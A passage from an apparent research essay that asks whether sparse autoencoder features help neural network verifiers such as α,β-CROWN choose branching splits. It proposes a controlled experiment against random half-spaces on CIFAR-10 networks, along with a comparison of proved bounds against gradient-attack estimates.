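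But the instability weakens the reason to expect features to work better than other half-spaces. The hope was that the network had learned a few quantities that determine whether the property holds, and that an SAE would find them. If most features change with the random seed, many of them may reflect the SAE more than the network. A useful split might then be no easier to find among the features than among random directions.

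Some evidence supports using these features as predicates. Paulo and Belrose found ReLU encoders with a sparsity penalty more stable than top-k encoders, and of the two, only ReLU encoders give half-spaces. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that the data determine the features under certain conditions. One condition is that features that occur together vary enough in strength. Checking the proofs in Lean, a program that verifies mathematics, revealed that the original version of this condition was too weak, but a stronger one restored the result. The theorem does not establish whether real activations satisfy such conditions.

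### The missing experiment

The direct test is to run feature splits and neuron splits on the same queries. The networks should be small image classifiers that α,β-CROWN can sometimes verify and sometimes not, such as the CIFAR-10 networks in Li and colleagues' experiments. Researchers would train a ReLU SAE on one hidden layer and compare four versions of the verifier:

- neuron splits only;
- up to five feature splits, followed by neuron splits;
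- up to five splits on random half-spaces, followed by neuron splits;
- up to five splits on the directions in which the activations vary most, followed by neuron splits.

The random half-spaces are the most important control. Any extra condition can tighten a bound, so an improvement over neuron splits alone would not show that the features mattered. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests more generally whether SAEs beat random baselines. All versions should choose their splits by the same method, such as FSB's, so that the test compares predicates rather than selection rules.

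The main result should be the number of queries solved within a time limit that includes the time spent bounding the features' scores. Repeating the test with several SAEs trained with different random seeds would show whether their instability matters for proofs. One could also compare features that people can describe with features they cannot, to find out whether interpretability matters.

The results may well be mixed, as they were for SABRE, whose new kind of split beat ordinary splits on ACAS Xu but not on CIFAR-10.

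For the second proposal, a smaller measurement would come first. On the same networks and input regions, a verifier could compute an upper bound on v·e, to be compared with the largest value found by sampling inputs and running a gradient attack. If the proved bound were many times larger than that value, the obstacle would be the verifier's loose bounds. If the attack found large errors, the SAE would be too inaccurate on those inputs, and a better verifier could not fix that.
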